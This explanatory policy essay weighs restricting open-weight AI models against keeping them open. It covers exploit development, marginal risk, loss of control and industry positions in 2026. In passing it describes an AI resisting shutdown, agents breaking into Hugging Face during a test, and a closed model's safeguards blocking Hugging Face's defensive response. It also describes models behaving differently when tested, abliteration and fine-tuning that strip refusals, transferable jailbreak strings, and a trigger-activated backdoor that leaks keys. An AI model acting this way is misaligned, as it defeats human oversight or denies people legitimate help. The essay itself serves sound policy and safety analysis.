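# Restricting open-weight AI models: catastrophic risk or faster exploit development?

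## Open weights, software exploits and what is in dispute

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers set during training, anyone may download, run and modify. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have published such models. Other models, such as Anthropic's Claude, run on computers the developer controls, and customers use them over the internet. As models have become better at writing software, they have also become better at breaking into it. Governments, companies and researchers now disagree about whether developers should keep publishing the weights of the most capable models.

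Some people hold that such a model could cause or enable a catastrophe, so nobody should be able to download it freely. Others hold that models mainly make existing kinds of hacking faster and cheaper, and that the right response is better defence. A third, more fatalistic view is that restriction is pointless because large firms and states can train such models anyway. People who hold these views often misunderstand one another, partly because they mean different things by "risk", "hacking" and "restriction".

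### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A language model converts text into numbers, combines them with billions of stored values called weights, and predicts the next piece of text. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly so that the outputs fit the training examples better. The trained weights hold most of what the model can do, and they fit in a set of files. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but copying the files costs almost nothing.

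Bengio and colleagues describe levels of access to AI models, ranging from secret to public. At the lowest level, no outsider can use the model. Next come chatbots on the developer's own site, then access through a programming interface, then an interface that also permits fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own examples. All of these count as closed. The next level is downloadable weights, and the highest is weights together with the training code and data. Most "open" models do not reach the highest level, so outsiders can change them but could not rebuild them from scratch. "Open-weight" is therefore a better name for them than "open source".

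The developer of a closed model controls users' access to it for as long as the service runs. It can watch for suspicious requests, train the model to refuse them, filter inputs and outputs, suspend accounts, fix a fault for every user at once, or withdraw the model. When Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

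Publishing the weights gives up nearly all of this. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that set open models apart: more people can get them, users can customise them further, users can run them on their own machines, the developer cannot take them back, and the developer cannot see or moderate their use. The published files keep the refusals that the developer trained into the model, but a user can remove them by fine-tuning or by "abliteration", a technique that stops a model from refusing requests. CBS News found more than 8,000 results for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Filters that run alongside the model are weaker still, since a user can leave them off; *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls them trivial to disable.

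The contrast between open and closed models is not absolute. Users also trick closed models with prompts known as jailbreaks, and a thief could steal closed weights, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. Many people who use open models rent computing power from a hosting company, which may be able to watch for abuse even if the developer cannot. But no one can monitor a user who has the weights and enough hardware to run the model, and the developer's later fixes reach only users who choose to install them.

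### From a flaw to damage

Suppose a company exchanges documents with its customers through a file-sharing program that is reachable from the internet. The program copies the name of each uploaded file into a fixed-size block of memory without checking the name's length. This mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. The vulnerability does no harm by itself, and an overlong name might only crash the program.

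To get further, the attacker has to build an exploit, which is working code or input that uses the vulnerability to make the system do what the attacker wants. Here the attacker must work out what lies in memory beyond the fixed stretch, compose a file name whose surplus characters overwrite an instruction address, and get past the protections in modern operating systems. This can take an expert days or weeks, and many flaws never yield a usable exploit.

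The attacker must then find organisations that run the vulnerable version and deliver the exploit to their servers without a firewall or monitoring system stopping it. Success gives the attacker access to one machine, but doing damage usually takes more work: stealing passwords, moving to other computers on the network, finding the valuable files, copying or encrypting them, and perhaps extracting a ransom. A defender can disrupt the attack at any of these points by updating the program, dividing the network so that an infected machine cannot reach the rest, or keeping offline backups that make paying a ransom unnecessary.

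A model that writes exploits quickly makes one step of an attack easier. How much more damage results depends on whether that step was holding attackers back. It does not hold back a criminal who gets in by emailing an employee a fake login page, because that attack needs no software exploit. But it may be the only obstacle for someone who knows of a flaw in widely used software and lacks the skill to exploit it.

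For an attacker, timing matters as much as skill. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix, usually because the maintainers don't know about it and so have had "zero days" to repair it. An n-day is a vulnerability that is already public or fixed but remains on systems that nobody has updated. The patch gap is the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' machines. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw.

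Suppose, for illustration, that a fix takes 30 days to reach nearly every machine and an attacker needs 40 days to turn the published fix into an exploit. By then, few vulnerable machines are left. If the attacker needs only two days, the last machines to be updated are exposed for four weeks, although the flaw is no worse and the defenders are no slower. Quick updating doesn't help against a zero-day until a defender finds the flaw, and a capable model may help defenders find it just as much as it helps attackers. Bengio and colleagues point to Big Sleep, a Google system for finding unknown flaws, which reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. In February 2026, they judged that AI had so far mainly increased the speed or scale of existing methods of attack. They add that cause is hard to establish, since better detection would also increase the number of recorded attacks.

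### Three questions, often run together

Loss of control means an AI system pursuing goals its operators did not intend, in ways they cannot stop or correct. It can cause harm even if no human wants it to. Bengio and colleagues define a loss-of-control scenario strictly, as one in which a system operates outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. An agent that breaks a rule and is shut down the same afternoon does not meet that definition, though it is a warning sign.

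Catastrophic misuse requires a person with bad intentions who uses the model as a tool, for instance to help make a pathogen or disable a country's electricity supply. Faster hacking of a familiar kind also involves a person using a tool, but it causes harms that companies and police already deal with: theft, extortion, espionage and temporary outages.

"Catastrophic" has no agreed threshold, but people in this debate generally use it for harm far beyond an ordinary crime or accident, such as thousands of deaths or the loss of hospitals and power across a country for weeks. "Existential" is much narrower and means human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its own future. A pandemic that killed ten million people would be catastrophic but not existential.

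Official and research documents tend to treat these separately. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 defined a class of powerful models by the dangers they might pose, and listed weapons of mass destruction, powerful offensive cyber operations and the evasion of human control as separate items. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise sets different research priorities for open-weight misuse and loss of control. For misuse, they include testing a model after deliberately retraining it for harm, filtering its training data, and tracing harmful models in circulation. For loss of control, they include developing tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and keeping a model's written reasoning honest enough for people to monitor.

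Evidence on one question therefore applies to the others only with extra argument. A model that writes a working exploit for a web browser has shown a skill, but that does not establish that it would pursue goals of its own or that anyone could use the exploit to cause mass death. Still, a system that had escaped its operators could use exploits to reach other computers, and enough simultaneous ordinary attacks on hospitals would amount to a catastrophe. The risks also need different remedies. Withholding weights would not prevent loss of control, which could begin inside a developer's own offices with an unpublished model, but publishing them would mean that no one could switch off every copy.

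### Marginal risk

By January 2025, there was a broad consensus that openness should be judged by marginal risk, the harm that releasing a model adds beyond what people could already do, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Under this test, a harmful use of an open model may not be a reason to withhold it if people could have done the same thing without it. Most of the argument since has been about how to apply the test.

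Kapoor and colleagues break the test into six steps: name the threat and who would carry it out, describe the risk that exists without open models, describe existing defences, look for evidence of the risk open models add, ask how easily new defences could counter that added risk, and state the assumptions. They applied this to the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities. Attackers, from lone hackers to states, already had tools for this, including "fuzzers", which feed a program many odd inputs to see what breaks it. Defenders had the same tools, layered protections, and bounties for people who report flaws. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the work with open models. Defenders could use the new models too, and a closed provider would not necessarily catch malicious users, because a request to find bugs looks much the same whoever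 sends it.

They judged the marginal risk low. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made such images much easier to produce and plausible defences were weak. So the framework does not automatically favour openness. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. The gaps did not make those studies wrong, but they left the added risk unproven.

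Kapoor and colleagues based their conclusion about cyber risk on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. These assumptions concern 2024 and the near future, and need to be rechecked for each generation of models. The conclusion covers finding software flaws, and they say that malware needs a separate analysis. They do not consider AI takeover, so their result has no bearing on loss of control, and they do not weigh the benefits of release against the risks.

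How much risk an open model adds depends on what it is compared with. The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) requires three comparisons in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024): with closed models, with other technologies such as search engines, and with open models that are already out. A new model might add a lot of risk compared with a search engine but almost none compared with an open model released a month earlier. The last comparison can mislead because small additions accumulate, as Bengio and colleagues warn. If each of ten releases raised the number of successful attacks by 5 percent over the one before, each would look tolerable, but together they would raise it by 63 percent.

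### What "restricting" can mean

A good deal of the public argument concerns prohibition; more than 70 companies, for example, urged policymakers in July 2026 not to prohibit open weights. Prohibition is one end of a range, most of which NTIA's *Policy Approaches* and NTIA's *Recommendations* set out:

- A ban. At its strictest, the public may not use the model in any form. A milder ban covers only the weights, and people can still use the model through the developer's service.
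- Export controls on weights, or rules that oblige hosting sites to keep restricted models off their platforms.
- Licensing, under which a firm needs permission to obtain the weights or a developer needs approval before publishing them.
- Testing before release, by the developer or an outside body, with publication depending on the result.
- Staged or structured access. Vetted researchers or defenders get the model first and others later, or different users may do different things with it.
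- A delay, after which the weights come out anyway. The point is to give defenders time to find and fix flaws with the model before attackers have it.

Testing an open model is harder than testing a closed one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that the test must measure the most a well-resourced group could make the model do by fine-tuning it, rather than how the model behaves at release. Publishing the weights under a licence that forbids certain uses is a weak restriction. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited. They favour a tiered system in which developers may release models more openly if they demonstrate safety.

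Every measure on the list has drawbacks, and stricter measures have greater ones. NTIA mentions less outside scrutiny of models, slower safety research, and the chance that talent and investment move to more permissive countries. The risk remains if other countries that can build such models do not restrict them too. None of these measures does much about weights that people have already downloaded.

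On 30 July 2024, after receiving 332 public comments, NTIA advised monitoring the open models then available and not restricting them. It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It called the marginal risk from hacking unclear, and thought that open models might only continue an older trend of attack tools becoming easier to get. It wanted the government to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a new ability appearing in closed models and appearing in open ones, and to keep restriction available in case the risks came to outweigh the benefits. NTIA recognised that, under this plan, the evidence that would justify a restriction might arrive only after someone had published the model. Open models have since become much better at hacking, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute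 in July 2026 as a sign that the runway has shortened.

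## The case for restricting the most capable open weights

People who favour restriction start from the weakness that NTIA recognised in its own plan: the evidence may arrive too late. Few of them want to ban open models as a category. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* asked who was leading this side of the argument and answered that nobody had admitted to it. What its supporters mostly propose is a limit on a small number of very capable models, at least until someone has tested them. Their argument runs roughly like this:

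1. Some models, now or soon, will be able to cause or enable extreme harm.
2. Once a developer publishes the weights, no one can recall them, see how people use them or keep the safeguards in place.
3. A developer who publishes a dangerous model therefore can't correct the mistake, while one who holds back a harmless model can publish it later.
4. Other ways of giving people access provide much of the benefit of open weights with less risk.
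5. So developers should hold back the weights of the most capable models until there is good reason to think that release is safe.

Some supporters of restriction mainly fear that people would misuse the most capable open-weight models, and others fear that nobody could control the models. Both groups rely on the claim that release is irreversible.

### Why a release cannot be undone

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues make an early and careful form of the argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), writing that publication has no "undo" function. They add that users usually want updates to ordinary software, because the flaws being repaired could hurt them, whereas a safety update to an AI model often takes away something the user could do before. The people the developer most wants to stop therefore have the most reason to keep the old version.

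Seger and colleagues also estimated that the largest version of Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023, cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while anyone could run it on rented chips for about $4 an hour. Some kinds of misuse would need very little running time, since an attacker might need to find only one critical flaw in a piece of infrastructure. They concede that removing a model's filters is easier than teaching it new dangerous skills, which takes suitable data, computing power and expertise.

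Releasing a model's weights can also weaken the safeguards of closed models. Researchers used the weights of two open models to find strings of characters that, when added to a harmful request, made the models comply. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights the researchers did not have.

Waiting to publish a model's weights can be worth it even when danger is unlikely, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, people would use it for five years, and a year of testing would show whether it is dangerous. Count each year of open use of a harmless model as one unit of benefit. Publishing at once gives an expected benefit of 0.98 × 5, or 4.9 units, minus 0.02 × 5, or 0.1, times the net harm a dangerous model would do each year. Waiting a year and publishing only if the model is harmless gives 0.98 × 4, or 3.92 units. Waiting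 is better if a dangerous model would do more than 9.8 units of net harm a year, about ten times the yearly benefit of a harmless one.

The example depends on assumptions that may fail. If a rival publishes an equally dangerous model after three months, waiting prevents only three months of harm. If the year of testing is inconclusive, the developer faces the same choice again, and a temporary delay can become permanent. Delay also causes harm, some of it irreversible. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use a closed model in its response, was blocked by the model's safeguards, and turned to a Chinese open-weight model. A defender without that alternative would have been worse off, and a later release would not have undone the loss.

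A published model stays the same while the world around it changes. A model that can find flaws in today's software becomes less dangerous as maintainers repair those flaws, but if a model helped someone design a pathogen, there would be no comparable way to update everyone's immune system. The irreversibility of publication is therefore a stronger reason for caution about biology than about hacking, although organisations that never update their software will still have the flaws that old models can find.

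### Where the comparison with open-source software fails

Defenders of open weights often point to open-source software, where publishing the code has helped people find and fix flaws. Seger and colleagues test the comparison with five questions from earlier work by Shevlane and Dafoe. The questions are whether attackers and defenders would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, how many more people will work on defence, whether a good fix exists, and how easily the fix spreads.

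Publication tends to be the better choice for software, because attackers would probably find the flaws anyway, a patch usually fixes the problem completely, and automatic updates deliver it. The case for publishing AI models is weaker. Nobody understands their internal workings well enough to locate the source of a fault reliably, fixes tend to be partial, and old versions stay in circulation. Seger and colleagues tentatively conclude that publishing AI models helps attackers more than publishing software does.

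Most of this reasoning concerns flaws in the AI model itself, such as a prompt that gets it to produce something harmful. It may not apply when a model finds flaws in other software. The remedy for a bug in a web browser, for example, is an ordinary patch, so the answers may be much closer to those for software.

They therefore recommend only that some highly capable models should not be open, "at least not initially", and say these models may become safe to publish as society's defences improve. By "extreme risks" they mean significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society, and they cite tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as an indication of scale. They thought the models of 2023 arguably fell short of this, but as a precaution they advised developers to assume that the next generation might reach it.

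In the meantime, they want developers to release models in stages, give selected auditors a private download or a research interface, and pay people who report safety problems. They expect some developers won't do this voluntarily, so they want governments to be able to enforce it through liability, licensing and fines.

A separate complaint is that developers decide for themselves whether their models are safe to release, and it doesn't depend on any particular estimate of the danger. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe how OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model, tested it by retraining it for malicious tasks, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without comparable tests. Özcan and colleagues consider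 OpenAI's procedure sensible, but object that the company set its own standard and no outsider checked the result. The tiered system they favour would replace such private judgments with common thresholds.

### Losing control of a model that anyone can run

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who won the 2018 Turing Award and chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, is the best-known person to connect open weights with the fear of losing control of AI. In his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he starts from an AI well beyond the systems of that year, one that matches or exceeds human experts at almost every task that requires no physical action. He thinks a narrower ability might be enough to get there, because an AI that matched the best human AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies and speed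 up the development of its successors.

He then argues that nobody knows how to make such a system reliably do what its developers intend. It might come to resist being switched off, because that would stop it from completing whatever task it has. Or a person might give it that goal. Open weights matter most in this second case, because anyone with a copy and the skill to retrain it could do so.

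Releasing a model's weights also means that no single operator can shut it down. In a statement to the US Senate, Bengio asked governments to require an off-switch that a regulator could trigger. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers in a crisis. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, supports the bill but points out that open-weight models "cannot have a kill switch". The bill in effect exempts them. To shut one down, everyone running a copy, in every country, would have to cooperate, including people who don't want to stop.

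This risk grows with the number of operators. Suppose 10,000 people independently run such a system, and each has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of letting it get permanently out of hand. The chance that at least one of them does is then almost 10 percent a year. These figures are invented, and the need for hardware would limit the number of operators. The calculation also makes closed models look safer than they are. A developer that serves one model to millions of people has a single point of control, but a hidden fault in that model would be present in every copy at once.

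Bengio doubts the common argument that if everyone had a powerful AI, good AIs would outnumber and defeat bad ones. He argues that an owner's good intentions don't guarantee that the AI will behave well, and that outnumbering an attacker helps less when the attacker can choose a method that is hard to defend against, such as releasing a pathogen prepared in secret. States have mostly avoided biological weapons because an epidemic can infect the people who started it, a risk an AI would not face. He compares publishing the weights of a human-level system with publishing the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus, which most people would not do even though they value open science.

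The virus comparison assumes that the model is as dangerous as the virus, which opponents dispute. Bengio acknowledged this condition in the same essay, where he wrote that openness was plausibly doing more good than harm to safety at the time, because academics could study the models and the models did not yet seem able to cause a catastrophe. He argued that somebody other than a chief executive should decide which weights stay private, not that all of them should.

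By September 2026 he thought the danger was much closer. He told the news agency AFP that AI needed controls similar to those on nuclear arms and that the central threat was autonomous agents that can break into companies, according to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, however, ran on closed models inside OpenAI's own test, so keeping the weights closed did not prevent the attack. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said the company had permanently deactivated the model responsible, according to a reporter's account that Mowshowitz quotes. No company could guarantee that for a model whose weights had been published.

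### Amodei's statement of July 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, puts more weight on misuse and on foreign governments. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the performance of the leading American ones. Reports followed that US officials were considering banning American companies from using such models, which prompted the letter in which more than 70 companies opposed prohibition. Anthropic did not sign, and on 27 July Amodei explained its position in a statement on its website.

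He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous abilities a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He says this risk doesn't depend on whether the model is open, since the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for an army or security ministry.

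His second fear does concern open weights. People might use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and the models themselves might have serious alignment problems, pursuing aims their developers did not intend. He argues that open models may carry more of this risk because they are hard to guard or monitor and impossible to withdraw. Banning American businesses from using them would not help, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them.

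He supports three measures instead. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and act against smuggling. It should also stop industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Finally, all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to undergo safety tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, with less capable models exempt. He thinks the tests would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate at least on biological weapons because they threaten it too.

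Only the testing rule directly concerns publishing weights. The other two are mainly about which country leads, and *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (Mishcon de Reya, 2026) rightly separates them from the safety case. Anthropic itself sells to the US government and its defence customers, so the complaint is about the wrong state having the capability, rather than any state having it.

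The testing rule applies to both open and closed models, but open models would have a harder time passing. If a closed model turned out to be dangerous, its developer could add a filter, restrict the risky functions to vetted customers, and apply again. The developer of an open model can't rely on either measure, because users can remove the filter and nobody vets them. If a failed test blocked release, some open models could pass only by lacking the dangerous ability, and for those models the rule would amount to a ban. Amodei responds that tests should be used to find out whether open models are riskier and whether better training methods can make them safer, instead of anyone deciding in advance. The statement does not specify what should happen to a model that fails.

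Mowshowitz accepts this consequence more bluntly, arguing that no law can both let anyone publish any model under any circumstances and protect against catastrophic misuse, so legislators have to choose. His argument is persuasive about the most dangerous models, if they exist, but it doesn't establish how dangerous a model has to be before legislators face that choice.

Amodei also disputes the claim in the companies' letter that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He fears, for example, that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years. This example does not apply as easily to software, where defenders can sometimes fix a flaw within hours. Mishcon de Reya finds the cyber argument sound in principle but considers it much stronger for models that consistently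 outperform human experts at attacking systems. In July 2026, the firm judged that the public evidence was incomplete on whether any model had reached that point.

### How likely the harm has to be

The smaller the potential harm, the more likely it must be to justify restricting a model's weights. Suppose publishing a model would bring benefits worth $100 million, and the worst plausible result is a wave of ransomware costing $1 billion. Publication is then worth it unless it raises the chance of that wave by more than 10 percentage points. Anyone who wants to restrict weights because of ordinary hacking therefore has to show that serious harm is fairly likely or would happen many times.

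Even a low probability of a pandemic that kills ten million people is enough to justify caution. If publishing a model raised that probability by one in 10,000, the expected toll would rise by 1,000 deaths. Most people would accept that risk only in return for very large benefits. Some would refuse it altogether, arguing that a society can recover from many small losses but perhaps not from one enormous loss.

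Critics sometimes compare this argument to Pascal's wager, which holds that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of infinite reward outweighs everything else. Such reasoning could justify banning almost any technology. Nobody can prove that a new genetic method or kind of encryption will never contribute to a disaster, and if the imagined disaster is big enough, no real benefit will outweigh it. Bengio's own standard is open to this objection because he asks developers of the most powerful systems to demonstrate safety before they finish training them, which no one can do completely for a tool with so many uses.

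Bengio replies that the probabilities are not tiny and the losses need not be infinite. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause harm on the scale of human extinction. Insurers and engineers regularly deal with a 5 percent chance of a finite but terrible loss. That answers the comparison with Pascal, but the 5 percent figure is for AI as a whole. A decision about open weights depends on how much risk publishing them adds, which the survey did not measure. Publication could account for most of the 5 percent or a tiny fraction of it.

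Restricting open weights could also carry a small risk of catastrophe. If only a handful of companies and governments have the most capable systems, one of them might use that position to dominate everyone else. Bengio himself says that the few organisations able to train such systems could gain immense power. He proposes putting outside interests on their boards and giving trusted researchers controlled access, but those safeguards could also fail. Since both restricting and releasing the weights carry a remote risk of catastrophe, choosing between them requires comparing how likely each catastrophe is.

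The objection has less force against a few months of testing for a handful of models. This is far less burdensome than a permanent ban, so a smaller and less certain danger can justify it. The case also differs from a general fear of new technology if tests have shown a specific dangerous ability, publication would spread that ability to people who lack it, and there is a stated condition for lifting the restriction. Without such a condition, a temporary restriction can easily become permanent, because there will always be some doubt about the safety of a model that anyone can retrain.

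### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free alternatives could take its customers. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that Anthropic was the only leading AI developer to refuse to sign the July letter, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that he uses fear to obtain rules that Anthropic can easily afford but start-ups and open-source developers cannot. Amodei rejects the charge, saying that protecting American AI companies from competition has never been his goal and that exempting less capable models would spare start-ups and universities. Mishcon de Reya calls this the right structure but adds that AI companies should not set the threshold alone.

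Anthropic's commercial interest does not make the irreversibility argument wrong, and Seger and colleagues, most of them at universities and policy institutes, also made the argument in 2023. The other side has commercial interests too. Nvidia, whose chief executive led the July letter, sells the chips that people use to run open models. But the signatures do not always match the signers' interests, since Google and OpenAI signed even though they sell closed models. Despite signing, OpenAI reportedly kept lobbying against open weights, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*.

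Anthropic's conduct gives its critics some stronger arguments. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) notes that when the US government pulled the company's Fable 5 model in June 2026, Anthropic made much the same case against restriction that the letter's signatories made a month later. In September it declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports a second refusal later that month, this time alongside OpenAI. Those tests were voluntary, so a company can decline them and still favour a law that binds everyone. But the refusals are awkward for a firm that wants testing to settle the question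 of open weights, and they suggest that voluntary testing would not be enough for closed models either.

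## The case that models mainly speed up ordinary hacking and weights should stay open

People who want weights to stay open mostly accept that a published model can't be recalled, but they dispute that hacking ability makes recall necessary. They argue that a model that finds flaws and writes exploits does work that skilled people already do, only faster and more cheaply. The flaws already exist in the software, and once a maintainer has fixed one and users have installed the fix, no attacker can exploit it. They conclude that the answer is to repair software faster and write it better, and that the people doing that work need the best models they can get.

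### Old flaws, found sooner

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, makes this argument about Claude Mythos. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but, because it was so good at finding flaws, gave it only to selected organisations, first 50 and later 200, under a programme called Project Glasswing. R Street argues that if a bank and an attacker had the same model, the bank would have the advantage. It could run the model on its own source code all day and fix flaws permanently, while the attacker could exploit only the flaws that remained.

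Giving defenders the same model as their attackers works well for a bank, which has its own code and engineers. It helps a small hospital much less, because the hospital runs software it bought and has to wait for the vendor to fix it.

R Street also doubts that limiting access keeps attackers out. It cites a test by Aisle, a start-up that sells vulnerability repair. Aisle gave eight cheap open-weight models the code containing a flaw that Mythos had found in the FreeBSD operating system, and all eight spotted it. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Aisle had already picked out the relevant code, so the models didn't have to search the rest of the operating system. Exploiting a flaw also takes much more than spotting it.

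A better measure of the speed-up is an index that Epoch AI, a research group, built from several hacking tests. Mythos scored about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025. That fits the idea that models speed up hacking, since on the old trend defenders would have faced such a model before the end of the year anyway.

But acceleration alone can still overwhelm maintainers. Suppose the maintainers of a group of programs can repair 100 serious flaws a month and receive reports of 80, so they keep up. If models raise the reports by half, to 120, the backlog grows by 20 a month and reaches 240 after a year, even though the flaws are no worse than before. If models also raise repairs to 130 a month, there is no backlog. The argument that models mainly speed up ordinary hacking is therefore reassuring only if repair speeds up about as much as discovery does.

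Vulnerability discovery is speeding up. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, expects about 66,000 newly catalogued vulnerabilities in 2026, after the count ran 46 percent above its February forecast. FIRST lists AI-assisted discovery as one of three causes. Another is a cataloguing firm working through old, unassigned reports, so the increase overstates the new danger.

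Ordinary hacking can still do a lot of damage. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, expects attacks to spread through flaws that everybody shares, as they once did. When a worm called SQL Slammer crippled much of the internet in January 2003, the investment bank where he worked cut itself off for a week to patch its systems. Companies recovered from such attacks, but at considerable cost.

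Someone can also support keeping weights open and still be alarmed by these models. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe calls an earlier Chinese open-weight model an emergency because attackers could use such models to find zero-days unobserved. He still wants the discussion to move beyond denying attackers access.

### The letter of July 2026

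On 24 July 2026, a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories on the first day. CBS News reported more than 70, including Google, and Microsoft's list had passed 270 by 3 August.

The signatories concede most of the irreversibility argument. They write that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that a developer loses control of weights on release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. In October, Microsoft and Nvidia went further in a joint guide for businesses, described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). They wrote that a provider's safeguards are "no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights, and advised companies running such models to supply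 their own controls. This advice is sensible for those companies, but it doesn't protect others from attackers who use the models.

The letter discusses only one kind of misuse, cyberattacks. It doesn't cover biological weapons or AI systems escaping control, so the signatories could be entirely right about hacking without weakening the other two arguments for restriction.

Supporters of open weights mainly argue that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. This is true, but a closed model would meet the need if its provider let defenders use it freely. The case for open weights therefore depends on how often providers turn defenders away, as happened to Hugging Face in July. Jaya Baloo, Aisle's security chief, argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* (2026) that such obstruction is hard to avoid, because building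 an exploit takes the same skill as judging how serious a flaw is and working out how to fix it. She compares limits on access to the American export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which she thinks mostly delayed defenders. She grants that such limits can raise attackers' costs and reduce the number of people able to use a new technique quickly, but thinks the harm to defenders outweighs this benefit. She offers no measurement of either, and her company sells to those defenders.

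Second, the signatories claim that openness makes models safer because many outsiders can examine them, as happened with open-source software. Seger and colleagues doubted that comparison, and a recent experiment supports them. The security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open models. A certain trigger caused the altered model to disclose a project's passwords and keys. The researchers thought that almost nothing companies run today would detect this. Still, someone who has the weights can test for such backdoors at length, retrain the model and study its internals, while a customer of a closed model has to trust the developer.

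The third claim, about concentrated power, is discussed at more length below. The letter also defends distillation, which Willison (2026) found to be the letter's only surprising feature in *Open letters about AI development*. Many smaller signatories build on models that others trained, so distillation may matter as much to them as open weights do.

Most signatories stand to gain from open models, not only Nvidia. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that a company's way of making money helps predict its position. Hugging Face hosts open models, the venture firms on the list fund start-ups that want cheap ones, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against attacks. Customers gain too. The bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90 percent when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise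 cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*

Some supporters of restrictions also have money at stake. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, repeats a claim that leading AI companies or their allies lobby the Trump administration for a ban every three to five months. The claim comes from one anonymous source, so it is weak evidence.

### Power in a few hands

Many supporters of open weights see restriction itself as a danger. If people come to need AI for most work, the owners of a few closed models could decide who may use it, for what and at what price. Astral Codex Ten, which takes no side, describes the difference between open and closed AI as one between free yeomen and corporate serfs. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the consequences of restriction for liberty and innovation outweigh any security risk from open models.

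The signatories add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. In June 2026, for example, the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most capable models, and according to R Street, everyone lost access as a result, including American and allied defenders. A company running its own copy of an open model would have kept working.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also argues that governments and AI companies put a lot of resources into restricting access while underfunding work that would make society harder to attack. It acknowledges that denying malicious people access may be part of the answer.

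Open weights disperse some power by letting many people use and alter a model, which is valuable, but somebody still has to pay to train the next one. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), which warns of "digital feudalism", admits that a few rich firms may be the only ones able to train the best models, and that they might share them only for a while. If those firms stopped sharing, users could keep the open models they already had but couldn't make the developers release new ones.

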